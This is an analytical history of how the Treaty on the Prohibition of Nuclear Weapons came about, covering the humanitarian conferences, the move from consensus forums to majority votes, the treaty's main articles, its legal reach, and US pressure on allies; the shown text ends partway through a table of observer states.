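Before 2017, governments discussed nuclear disarmament mostly in bodies that work by consensus, where any state present could block a decision. A single nuclear power could therefore stop a ban. Between 2010 and 2016, the ban's supporters moved the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. This made the treaty possible, but it also meant that they would write it without the states that own the weapons.

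### The wording of 2010

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty, and they try to adopt a final document by consensus. The May 2010 document (United Nations, 2010) contains an agreed action plan. In one of its principles, the members express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirm that all states must comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. Switzerland had pressed for wording of this kind. Two weeks before the conference, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, had urged governments to stop treating nuclear weapons purely as a matter of military doctrine and power politics.

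Some states wanted much more. The UN Secretary-General had proposed that governments consider negotiating a nuclear weapons convention, a single treaty that would ban the weapons and set out how to dismantle and verify every arsenal. The conference only "notes" this proposal, which commits no state to act on it. The document also records that a majority of the parties wanted specified timelines for the final phase of disarmament. But the conference worked by consensus, so the majority could not insist on them, and the action plan sets no date for eliminating any weapons.

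The same plan recognised the "legitimate interests" of states without nuclear weapons in stopping the nuclear powers from improving their arsenals. This came close to granting those states standing, but the plan gave them no way to use it. It sent the practical work to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that also needs consensus, even to agree on a programme of work. According to the document, the Conference had been unable to start negotiations for more than a decade.

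### "Under any circumstances"

Supporters of the humanitarian approach used the sentence from 2010 as a mandate. In May 2012 Switzerland read a joint statement on behalf of 16 states at a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review. Diplomats revised the statement and presented it at later UN meetings, each time with more signatories. It had 35 by October 2012, 80 when South Africa read it in April 2013, 125 when New Zealand read it in October 2013, 155 in October 2014, and 159 when Austria's foreign minister, Sebastian Kurz, delivered it in April 2015.

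A statement of this kind creates no obligations, so governments give up little by signing one. One version, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Humanitarian Impacts* (2026), describes the subject as affecting "each and every citizen of our interconnected world" and asks that the humanitarian consequences inform all work under the NPT, but does not ask for a ban.

Most states under the American nuclear umbrella objected to one phrase in the statement, which declared that the survival of humanity required that nuclear weapons never be used again "under any circumstances". They thought that deterrence needs a credible threat to use the weapons in some circumstances. The drafters kept the phrase, although dropping it could have gained these states' support. Australia organised a rival statement without it, which 26 states had joined by 2015. Japan, Norway, Denmark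 and Iceland were among the few umbrella states that signed the original anyway. All four voted against negotiating a ban in October 2016, so the 159 signatures overstate the support for a treaty.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway chose to host its own conference in Oslo rather than raise the evidence at the Conference on Disarmament or wait for the next NPT review. No state could block the agenda in Oslo because there was nothing to adopt. Attendance grew at each of the two conferences that followed.

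| Conference | Date | States | What the host concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Norway | 4–5 March 2013 | 127 | No adequate relief is likely, and the effects cross borders; no call for a treaty |
| Nayarit, Mexico | 13–14 February 2014 | 146 | Time to start negotiating a legally binding instrument |
| Vienna, Austria | 8–9 December 2014 | 158 | Both a ban and a step-by-step approach recorded; a separate Austrian pledge |

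Eide kept the Oslo meeting to facts. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) says the meeting aimed for a "facts-based understanding" of what a detonation does. Apart from the findings, it records only an interest in further discussion and Mexico's offer to host it. The opening speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents and statements from the conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* included a senior UN relief official, a representative of ICAN and Peter Maurer, by then the ICRC's president. The Red Cross was especially useful to the organisers because it could speak about relief with authority and belonged to no bloc. ICAN, a coalition of campaign groups founded in Melbourne in 2007, coordinated the non-governmental groups and pressed governments for a ban.

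The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away, though India and Pakistan attended. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing the main alternative to a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* reports that at the Conference on Disarmament in March 2013, a diplomat defended a step-by-step approach that included every state with nuclear weapons, and argued that a ban was not the right way to eliminate them. The nuclear powers would first reduce their arsenals, bring the test ban into force and stop producing bomb material. A prohibition would come near the end, when few weapons remained. The great advantage of this approach is that the nuclear powers take part in every step. But they also decide when to take each one, and the Conference had not taken any since 1996.

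In Nayarit the Mexican chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, went further than Eide. Eide had called adequate relief unlikely and said that building the capacity for it "might not be possible". Gómez Robledo's chair's summary, *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), called the lack of capacity "a fact" and said that building it "would not be possible". The main UN study of relief did not come out until six months later, so the stronger wording probably owed more to politics than to new evidence.

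Gómez Robledo then called for a legally binding instrument and a diplomatic process with a specific timeframe because, he said, "in the past, weapons have been eliminated after they have been outlawed." Putting prohibition before elimination reversed the order of the step-by-step approach. ICAN's campaigners had come to the same view. They had earlier favoured a comprehensive convention, but writing one would have required the nuclear powers' help, whereas other states could draft a short prohibition by themselves.

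The participants had not negotiated this call. The summary presents it as "the view of the Chair", so no participant could veto it or was committed to it. Acheson, Fihn and Harrison, in *Report from the Nayarit Conference*, saw "momentum for a ban" and took the chair to mean that the process should finish by August 2015, the 70th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had called the anniversary an "appropriate milestone", which is vaguer. *The meaning of Nayarit*, a commentary from the security think tank BASIC, treats it as remarkable that states which had sat "mute for decades" were talking at all, but leaves open whether they would take responsibility for the problem themselves.

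Austria had to manage a more divided meeting in Vienna because the United States and the United Kingdom attended for the first time. The agenda covered the effects and risk of a detonation and the law that applies to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015) quotes the chair's summary as reporting that many delegations wanted humanitarian considerations at the core of all disarmament talks. *Vienna conference closes* (Tanaka) reported that the summary included both the ban and the step-by-step approach but laid out no clear path to the next step. According to a note in the full report, *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Austria presented it under its "sole responsibility".

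### The Humanitarian Pledge

Austria solved the problem by issuing a separate national pledge alongside the balanced summary. In it, the government promised to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. The legal gap was the absence of a general ban like those on biological and chemical weapons. Other governments could endorse the pledge, and those that disliked it could not block or dilute it.

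Article 36's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons*, a statement from a British member group of ICAN, shows where the leading governments stood at the end of the conference. Mexico again called for a diplomatic process to begin, while South Africa said it was considering its role in future meetings. Thomas Nash of Article 36 thought the pledge supplied "everything we need" to start, but the start was still about two years away. The pledge did not mention a treaty, so a government could endorse filling the gap while still hoping for a convention or some other instrument, which probably made the pledge easier to sign.

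By the time the NPT review conference opened in April 2015, 66 states had endorsed the pledge. More joined as the conference went badly, bringing the total to 107 by its end. Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* dates Austria's renaming of the text as the Humanitarian Pledge to May 2015. The total eventually reached 127. The Arms Control Association lists all 127 states under December 2014, but that is the date of Austria's original pledge.

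### From consensus to a majority

On 22 May 2015 the NPT review conference closed with only a procedural report. Its members could not agree on substance despite "intensive consultations", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026). The immediate cause was that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected the plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of a ban took the failure as proof that consensus forums could not deliver disarmament. It shows how easily consensus breaks down, but it wasn't a straightforward refusal to discuss a ban.

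That autumn Mexico led a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to set up an open-ended working group, meaning one that any UN member may join. The nuclear-weapon states indicated they could accept a group that worked by consensus. Mexico and its partners insisted on the Assembly's rules, which allow votes, and won by 135 to 12 with 33 abstentions.

The group met in Geneva in February, May and August 2016. Delegations discussed at least four routes: a comprehensive convention, a short ban, a framework agreement to which states could add protocols, and a series of smaller "building blocks" with the ban coming late. The chair, Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, hoped for a report that everyone could accept, but on the last day Australia asked for a vote. The group adopted the report by 68 to 22 with 13 abstentions. It recommended that talks on a binding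 prohibition of nuclear weapons begin in 2017, with total elimination as the eventual goal. Australia's objection ended up giving the ban's supporters a clear recommendation and evidence that they could win a vote on it.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa turned the recommendation into a resolution. The First Committee adopted it on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. North Korea voted in favour but did not attend the talks. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other five nuclear-armed states voted against. Norway, which had hosted the first conference under a different government, also voted against.

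| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | In favour, as a share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, autumn 2015: create the working group | 135 | 12 | 33 | 92% |
| Working group, August 2016: adopt its report | 68 | 22 | 13 | 76% |
| First Committee, October 2016: negotiate in 2017 | 123 | 38 | 16 | 76% |
| General Assembly, December 2016: confirm the talks | 113 | 35 | 13 | 76% |
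| Negotiating conference, July 2017: adopt the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

The October resolution received 123 votes in favour and 38 against, according to the Arms Control Association. Even the most important General Assembly decisions need only two-thirds of the members that vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. With 123 states in favour, opponents would have needed 62 votes to stop the resolution. In a consensus body, any one of the 38 could have stopped it.

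This manoeuvre had precedents. When India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 to 3. In 2013 the Assembly also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked consensus on it. But in both cases a few states were blocking a text that most of the major powers had helped to write, whereas in 2016 the objectors included four of the five permanent members of the Security Council and nearly all of NATO.

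A majority in the Assembly can convene a conference, but it cannot bind the states that lose the vote. The supporters moved from a forum where the nuclear powers could block any agreement to one where they could not block a treaty but could ignore it. This was reasonable for states that had got almost nothing from the consensus forums in twenty years. But for anyone who thinks that only the owners of the weapons can disarm, the move gave up the essential requirement that the nuclear powers agree.

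### Four weeks of negotiation

About 130 governments met in New York in the last week of March 2017, and Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided. She wrote a first draft from their comments and issued it on 22 May. The second round ran from 15 June to 7 July, so the delegations needed little more than four weeks of meetings. Negotiators in Geneva had spent over a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a long annex on verification. The ban treaty's negotiators saved time by leaving detailed verification rules for later.

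ICAN and the ICRC took part in the discussions and proposed wording, but only governments could vote. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member taking part, and its government had come after pressure from parliament. It considered the draft incompatible with its duties to the alliance and too weak on verification. The near-unanimity mostly reflects which states attended, since only 124 voted, 53 fewer than in the First Committee the previous October.

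The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) clearly draws on the conferences. Its preamble repeats the Oslo findings almost word for word, recognising that the consequences of nuclear weapons "cannot be adequately addressed" and "transcend national borders". It then makes explicit what the Oslo summary had only implied, that these consequences give every state standing on the issue. It describes the risks as a matter of "the security of all humanity" and makes preventing nuclear use a duty of every government, with or without the weapons. Its reference to the "ethical imperatives" for disarmament echoes a resolution that South Africa had introduced in 2015.

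In the preamble, the treaty's members also consider that "any use" of nuclear weapons would be unlawful, even by a state whose survival is at stake. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice had concluded that using the weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide about a state using them in extreme self-defence with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that point, and the president's casting vote settled the wording.

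### Where Article 1 draws the line

Article 1 forbids each member, "never under any circumstances", to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- transfer them to anyone, or receive them or control over them;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things, or seek such help;
- allow another state to station them on its territory.

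Most members had already promised under the NPT not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. For them, the treaty adds bans on use, threats, encouragement and stationing. UNODA's *Treaty overview* also describes a duty to prevent and suppress forbidden activities by people under a member's jurisdiction, which under Article 5 includes imposing criminal penalties.

The negotiators could have banned only the use of nuclear weapons, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for chemical and biological weapons in war. Many parties to the Protocol reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and several kept large chemical stockpiles for decades. Governments did not agree to ban possession of biological weapons until 1972, or of chemical weapons until 1993. Since 1982, India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asks for a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, and China and Pakistan have usually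 voted for it. A treaty limited to use might therefore have attracted some nuclear-armed states, but it would also have let them keep all their warheads and continue to practise deterrence.

The humanitarian argument supported a stricter line. The preamble calls complete elimination "the only way to guarantee that nuclear weapons are never used again" and includes detonation by accident or miscalculation among the dangers. A state that has promised never to use its weapons can still launch one after a false alarm. If no country can cope with the consequences, as the Oslo conference concluded, a rule that applies only at the moment of use comes too late. Inspectors can also look for weapons and factories in peacetime, but cannot check an intention not to fire. So the treaty sets the catastrophic threshold at possession. Defenders of deterrence will reply that this counts the risk of keeping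 the weapons but ignores the risk of giving them up, and the preamble does not, in fact, compare the two.

The negotiators disagreed more about threats. Whyte Gómez's first draft banned use but did not mention threats, and some delegations thought the UN Charter's general rule against threatening force was enough. Others argued that deterrence is a standing threat and that omitting threats would seem to accept deterrence, and the final treaty bans them. Proposals to explicitly ban military planning and the financing of nuclear weapons failed, though their supporters argue that the ban on assistance covers both.

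These clauses matter most to umbrella states, because it is hard to see how a government could ask an ally to threaten nuclear use on its behalf without encouraging a forbidden act. Joining would not necessarily mean leaving an alliance, since the treaty does not ban military pacts with nuclear-armed states. Kazakhstan, an ally of Russia, and the Philippines, an ally of the United States, are both members. But a NATO member that joined would have to renounce the nuclear part of its defence, end its role in nuclear planning, and send home any nuclear weapons on its soil.

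### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Under Article 4, a state may destroy its nuclear weapons and then join the treaty, or join first and destroy them under a plan that the other members approve. South Africa took the first route with the NPT when it dismantled its bombs around 1990, joined in 1991, and later let the IAEA check the result. Article 4 does not cover South Africa, because it applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017.

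| | Destroy, then join | Join, then destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on the day of joining | None | Taken off operational status immediately |
| Plan | None needed | Submitted within 60 days, negotiated with an international authority, then approved by the members |
| Deadline for destruction | Before joining | Ten years, extendable by up to five |
| Verification | An international authority confirms that the programme has ended irreversibly | The same authority negotiates the plan and verifies the elimination |
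| IAEA safeguards | Talks begin within 180 days of joining; agreement in force within 18 months of joining | Talks begin by the time the plan is complete; agreement in force within 18 months of their start |

The treaty text left the deadline to the members' first meeting, held in Vienna in June 2022, which set it at ten years. The meeting also gave states that host another country's weapons 90 days from joining to have them removed.

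Neither route suits a state that would disarm only if its rivals did the same. Article 4 would require a government that joined alone to stand down its nuclear forces at once, whatever its rivals did. Several nuclear-armed states could agree to join on the same day, but they would have to negotiate that separately, which would be the hard part. Article 4 is more useful as evidence that nuclear powers can join the treaty than as a plan any of them is likely to follow.

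### Duties to victims

Under Article 6, a member must provide medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and social inclusion to people under its jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. It must also take measures to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other members "in a position to do so" to help with money, equipment or expertise. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting affected members.

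This makes the injured country's own government the first to act. The negotiators borrowed the model from the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions because governments already have human-rights duties to their own people, and a treaty can bind only the states that join it. If the negotiators had made the testing states solely responsible, Kiribati's victims would have had a claim against Britain and the United States that neither would recognise. Awkwardly, the obligations fall on Kazakhstan and Kiribati, while the clause about states that tested the weapons applies to no current member with a large testing programme. Article 6 preserves other states' duties under international law, so an affected country gives up no existing claim by joining. But the Marshall Islands' complaint that victims must pay for the damage is still fair, because help from other members is voluntary in practice.

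### Fifty ratifications

A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and becomes bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. Under Article 15, the nuclear ban treaty enters into force 90 days after the fiftieth ratification, regardless of which states ratify. Honduras was the fiftieth state to ratify, on 24 October 2020, a day after Jamaica and Nauru, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

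The negotiators avoided the kind of rule used in the test-ban treaty, which can enter into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. According to the 2010 NPT document, 35 of them had done so. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, thirty years after the General Assembly adopted it. A similar condition in the ban treaty would have given the nuclear powers back their veto. But under the easier rule, the ban treaty's entry into force is not evidence that the nuclear powers consent to it.

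Members may not attach reservations, which are statements excluding part of a treaty. They may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised their supreme interests, wording borrowed from the NPT. Many negotiators disliked this wording because it implies that a country's security might justify acquiring nuclear weapons, but they accepted it as a compromise and set the withdrawal period at twelve months, compared with three under the NPT. A state at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over.

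### States outside the treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United States has not joined the ban treaty, so it does not violate the treaty by keeping warheads in Montana. The treaty can still constrain the United States indirectly, because members may not host US nuclear weapons or help the United States use them.

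The prohibition might bind a country that never joins the treaty, but only through customary international law. A customary rule forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A treaty can start or speed up this process, and the resulting rule then applies to almost every state. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice required state practice to be extensive and "virtually uniform", including among the states "whose interests are specially affected".

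Nuclear possession fails the first test by a wide margin. Nine states keep the weapons, more than thirty rely on them, and together they contain well over half of the world's population. In 1996 the Court found no comprehensive customary ban even on use. It saw an emerging legal conviction against the weapons, held back by "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence", and that adherence has not weakened since.

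The second test raises the question of standing again. Nuclear-armed states can claim to be specially affected, since the rule would take away their weapons. Supporters of the ban can answer that countries facing fallout, famine or the wreckage of old tests are affected at least as much. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, gave that answer some support in 2018 when it advised against equating "specially affected" with powerful. That reading would give states without nuclear weapons a greater part in shaping any rule, but it would not let them disregard the nuclear powers' practice.

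Even if a customary rule did form, the nuclear powers would have another defence. A state that clearly objects while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is generally not bound by it as a "persistent objector". The nuclear powers have a strong claim to that status. The United States, the United Kingdom and France declared on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend ever to join it, and in October 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states jointly rejected any claim that it contributes to customary law.

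One exception is peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, from which no state may exempt itself. A norm becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, so a ban that most of the great powers and their allies oppose does not qualify. A customary ban on use is somewhat easier to imagine, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But restraint counts towards custom only if states believe the law requires it, and the nuclear powers can attribute theirs to prudence. For the foreseeable future, the treaty will almost certainly bind only its members.

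### Safeguards and verification

Critics have also attacked the obligations that the treaty places on the states that do join. One complaint is that Article 3 requires members without nuclear weapons to have only a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This is the standard inspection agreement under the NPT, and it concentrates on material that a state has declared. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite such an agreement, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for hidden work. Critics thought that a new treaty should have made the Protocol compulsory.

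Article 3 sets the same minimum safeguards as the NPT, but it also requires members to keep any safeguards obligations they had when the ban treaty entered into force in January 2021. A member that had an Additional Protocol by then cannot drop it without breaking the ban treaty, although the NPT alone would allow it to. The wording is less clear about whether members must also keep a Protocol they accepted later. Article 4 sets a tougher standard for former nuclear powers, whose safeguards agreements must give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material exists anywhere in the country. On balance, the ban treaty is slightly stricter than the NPT on safeguards, but its drafters missed an opportunity to require the better inspections of every member.

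Verification of disarmament is a bigger gap. Article 4 assigns this work to a "competent international authority", but the Arms Control Association notes that the treaty does not specify which one. The members have yet to choose it. Checking that a state has dismantled its warheads is harder than checking a power station. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one, and that no others are hidden. Nobody has yet designed the inspections that a nuclear power would be accepting if it joined today.

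Supporters answer that they could not sensibly have designed verification procedures in 2017. The states with the necessary knowledge were absent, and a scheme written without them would probably have needed rewriting as soon as one of them showed an interest. Article 8 allows the members to add protocols on verification later. This is a good defence of the drafting, but supporters who make it concede that the treaty is at present a prohibition, and that the procedures for carrying out disarmament would have to be negotiated with the nuclear powers.

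### Does the treaty conflict with the NPT?

The most serious legal accusation against the ban treaty is that it undermines the NPT. One version, which the Arms Control Association calls "forum shopping", is that a state could choose whichever treaty suited it better and escape the stricter duties of the other. This is hard to sustain, because joining the ban treaty releases no state from the NPT, and all the ban treaty's members also belong to the NPT, so they have to obey both. A government that left the NPT but stayed in the ban treaty would still be forbidden to build a bomb and have to accept IAEA safeguards.

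A better argument relies on Article 18, which protects members' obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". This seems to place the ban above the NPT if the two ever conflict. The drafters could have given the NPT priority, as some governments wanted, but instead they called it the "cornerstone" of the disarmament regime in the preamble, which carries much less legal weight.

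But the two treaties would conflict only if one required what the other forbids. The NPT does not oblige any state to possess nuclear weapons, host them or rely on them for protection. It defines five nuclear-weapon states and tolerates their arsenals while Article VI is carried out, so a state can give up its weapons without breaking the treaty. Latin American countries had already banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature, and Article VII of the NPT expressly allows such regional bans. The states that negotiated the ban can also argue that they were carrying out their own duty under Article VI.

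Opponents also deny that there was a legal gap to fill. In their view, Article VI already provides the route to disarmament, and the nuclear powers need only follow it when conditions allow. Supporters reply that a duty to negotiate is not a prohibition, and that since 1970 the nuclear powers themselves have judged whether conditions allow disarmament. The underlying dispute is about who may decide when disarmament is due. The two treaties are legally compatible, and a state can comply fully with both. They may still compete for diplomats' time and governments' loyalty, but that is a political question that Article 18 cannot settle.

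## Boycotts, pressure and observers

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in writing the ban treaty, and no rule obliged them to. Keeping the umbrella states out was harder, and the United States put most of its effort into doing so. Many of these states had attended the early humanitarian conferences, and they had to choose between the new process and the ally protecting them.

### The joint absence from Oslo

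The five nuclear-weapon states consulted one another before staying away from the Oslo conference of March 2013. Laura Kennedy, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said so at the time, according to the Arms Control Association. The British ambassador, Joanne Adamson, wanted all efforts to go into getting the Conference on Disarmament back to work. Her Russian colleague feared that Oslo might "pull apart" its agenda, and the Chinese ambassador warned that discussions outside that body or the UN would undermine existing processes, as Reaching Critical Will reported. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the five states' key criticism was that meetings like Oslo drew attention away from practical steps that could prepare for further reductions.

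This complaint is hard to credit because the Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked for more than 15 years, and two days in Oslo could hardly delay its work. Adamson gave a more convincing reason when she said, as Reaching Critical Will also reported, that Britain disagreed with campaigners about whether nuclear weapons are illegitimate. A government with that view has little to gain from a conference about what the weapons do to people. The European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security, pointed out that the five confer in private, so little is known about how they reached their decision.

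The boycott did not spread. India, Pakistan and Japan went to Oslo, and so did 24 of the 28 NATO members at the time, all except Bulgaria and the alliance's three nuclear powers. A month later, Fihn (2013) argued in *With or without them* that if the five boycotting states had hoped to discourage discussion, they had "completely failed", because the subject dominated a day of the next NPT meeting.

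The United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference of December 2014 after boycotting the earlier conferences. France, Russia and China still sent no official delegation. The United States announced its decision a month ahead and said it would not join negotiations on a ban or preparations for them. In Vienna, the United States and Britain defended deterrence and the step-by-step approach to disarmament.

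They came late, since the Mexican chair had called for a legally binding instrument in Nayarit ten months earlier. Harries (2017), in *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty*, thinks American hostility was probably a mistake, because many participants had legitimate concerns and the boycott of the first two conferences only frustrated them further. His view carries some weight because he opposes the ban. It is impossible to know whether earlier attendance would have kept the conferences to questions of fact, but it would at least have made it harder to argue that the nuclear powers refused to listen.

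### The American paper of October 2016

None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the working group that met in Geneva in 2016, according to UNIDIR. All 22 votes against its report that August therefore came from states with no nuclear weapons of their own, most of them American allies. Ten days later Anita Friedt, a senior State Department official, urged all states to reject "unrealistic efforts to ban nuclear weapons" and called such a treaty "polarizing and unverifiable", the Arms Control Association (2016) reported.

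On 17 October, ten days before the First Committee voted on whether to negotiate, the United States sent its NATO allies an informal diplomatic paper, which ICAN (2016) publicised after it leaked. American officials wrote that efforts to ban nuclear weapons or delegitimise deterrence were "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's basic policies. They asked allies and partners to vote no rather than "merely abstain", and to stay out of any talks that followed. Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no.

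It is difficult to say how many votes the paper changed. Most of the allies had already opposed a ban in August, before they received the paper. Japan, which was not in NATO but was also under American protection, abstained in August and voted no in October, as the United States wished. But North Korea had tested a nuclear device in September, which gave Japan its own reason to change its vote. The French foreign ministry also lobbied, writing to French members of the European Parliament to ask them to oppose a resolution in favour of the talks, but the Parliament passed it.

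The Americans based their warnings on an annex to the working group's report, which listed provisions that a treaty might contain. Dan Joyner, a law professor, wrote in Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) that these seemed to be only possibilities to consider. *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, made the same objection. The treaty that negotiators adopted in 2017 can be compared with the fears expressed in the American paper and by Western critics of a ban.

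| Feared effect on an ally that joined | In the 2017 treaty |
|---|---|
| It could no longer host American nuclear weapons | Article 1 forbids stationing |
| It could not let nuclear weapons pass through its territory, airspace or waters | No mention of transit |
| It could not take part in nuclear planning | No explicit ban, though supporters think the ban on assistance covers it |
| It could not subscribe to a nuclear doctrine | No explicit ban, though asking an ally for nuclear protection probably counts as encouragement |

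American officials also claimed that a ban could affect states outside it, even before it entered into force. The passage, quoted in a reader's comment below Joyner's post, relies on the rule that a state must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed but not yet ratified. An ally might therefore stop cooperating on nuclear matters as soon as it signed.

All these effects depend on allies joining. Washington stood to lose access to bases, ports and airspace, along with its allies' public agreement that nuclear deterrence is legitimate. None of the effects would have removed a warhead from an American silo or submarine. Good Authority, a political science site, describes NATO's cohesion as the more immediate American concern, though officials rarely said so.

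ICAN took the paper as proof that Washington expected a significant impact from a treaty it was publicly calling meaningless. Harries explains that both American claims can be true, because a ban might do nothing to bring about a world without nuclear weapons and still damage the arrangements by which the United States protects its allies. The paper is good evidence of what American officials worried about, but much weaker evidence of what a ban would do, because they were writing to persuade and had reason to describe the worst case.

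### Protest, refusal and a request to withdraw

When the talks opened on 27 March 2017, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, stood outside the General Assembly hall with British, French and other diplomats and told reporters that almost 40 countries were not taking part. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban.

North Korea had voted for the talks the previous October, seven weeks after its fifth nuclear test, and then boycotted them like the other eight nuclear-armed states. It gave up nothing by voting for them and could present itself as a supporter of disarmament. This supports Haley's doubts about North Korea, and is also a reason not to treat votes for a negotiation as promises to accept the result.

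On 7 July, the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said jointly why they would never join it. They said that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban which did not address the security concerns behind deterrence could not eliminate "a single nuclear weapon". They also said that their legal obligations would not change. In September NATO published a statement by the whole alliance that used the same words about its members' obligations and asked partner countries considering the treaty to "seriously reflect" on its implications. The Netherlands, which had attended the negotiations, now joined its allies in rejecting the treaty.

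A White House official worried in August 2017 that treaty members would have to give up a "security relationship" with nuclear-armed countries, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, but the treaty contains no such rule. Christopher Ford, who handled these questions in the first Trump administration, made a broader objection in New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the “Ban”*. He argued that the NPT obliges the United States to negotiate on effective disarmament measures, not ineffective ones, and that the country probably had a moral duty to oppose measures that made the world less stable.

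In October 2020, when the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it required, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). American officials recognised these countries' "sovereign right" to join but told them they had made "a strategic error". They claimed that all five nuclear-weapon states and America's NATO allies were united against the treaty's possible repercussions, and that the treaty set back verification and endangered the NPT.

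Fihn, by then ICAN's director, called the letter unprecedented and accused the United States of pressing governments to break their duty to promote the treaty. The second charge was premature because the treaty was not yet in force, so the duty did not yet bind anyone. Her claim that the nuclear powers were nervous was better supported, since a government that considers a treaty irrelevant does not usually ask others to leave it. None of the countries withdrew, and the fiftieth ratification came within days.

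Under American pressure, allies thus acted as Washington wanted, but countries that had already ratified the treaty did not. This is most likely because those countries did not rely on American nuclear weapons, so Washington could not credibly warn them that they would lose protection. The letter also reached them after their parliaments had acted, when withdrawing would have meant publicly reversing themselves under foreign pressure.

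### The Netherlands and Sweden

Twenty-four NATO members went to the Oslo conference, but four years later the Netherlands was the only one of the alliance's 29 members to take part in the treaty negotiations. Chatham House (2021) cites a motion in the Dutch parliament on 28 April 2016 as an important reason the Netherlands took part. Campaigners had collected more than 40,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons, enough under Dutch rules to require a parliamentary debate, and members then pressed the government to support international talks.

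The Dutch government faced opposing pressure from its parliament and its ally. It abstained in October 2016, sent a delegation to the New York negotiations in 2017, and cast the only vote against the treaty after the other delegations did not meet its objections. Parliament could force the government to attend but not to support the treaty. The delegation had little leverage because everyone knew that a NATO government was unlikely to sign, and the others had enough votes without it.

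Sweden, which belonged to no alliance at the time, voted for the treaty in July 2017. Within weeks the Swedish press reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could harm military cooperation with the United States. The government appointed Lars-Erik Lundin, a former diplomat, to study the consequences of joining. In January 2019 he advised against it, citing unclear provisions in the text and the risk to Sweden's defence cooperation. That July the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, who lacked broad support in parliament for signing, announced that Sweden would not sign the treaty as it stood but would observe its meetings.

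American pressure was only one influence on this decision, and it is unclear how much it mattered. The legal doubts were real, and Lundin's inquiry let ministers examine them in public. But Sweden already knew most of the text's weaknesses when it voted yes. Voting in New York carried little risk, whereas signing might have lost Sweden the help of countries it expected to rely on if Russia attacked.

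### Observers, 2022 to 2026

Non-members are invited to the treaty's meetings as observers, who may speak and submit papers but not vote. An umbrella state can therefore attend without giving up nuclear protection. When Norway observed in 2023, it said that it was taking no step towards joining and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence.

The figures for the first three meetings come from the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022), its *Report of the second Meeting of States Parties* (2023) and its *Rapport de la troisième Réunion des États Parties* (2025).

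| Meeting | Dates and place | Observer states | Norway | Germany | Japan | Other umbrella states observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 21–23 June 2022, Vienna | 34 | Yes | Yes | No | Australia, Belgium, Netherlands |
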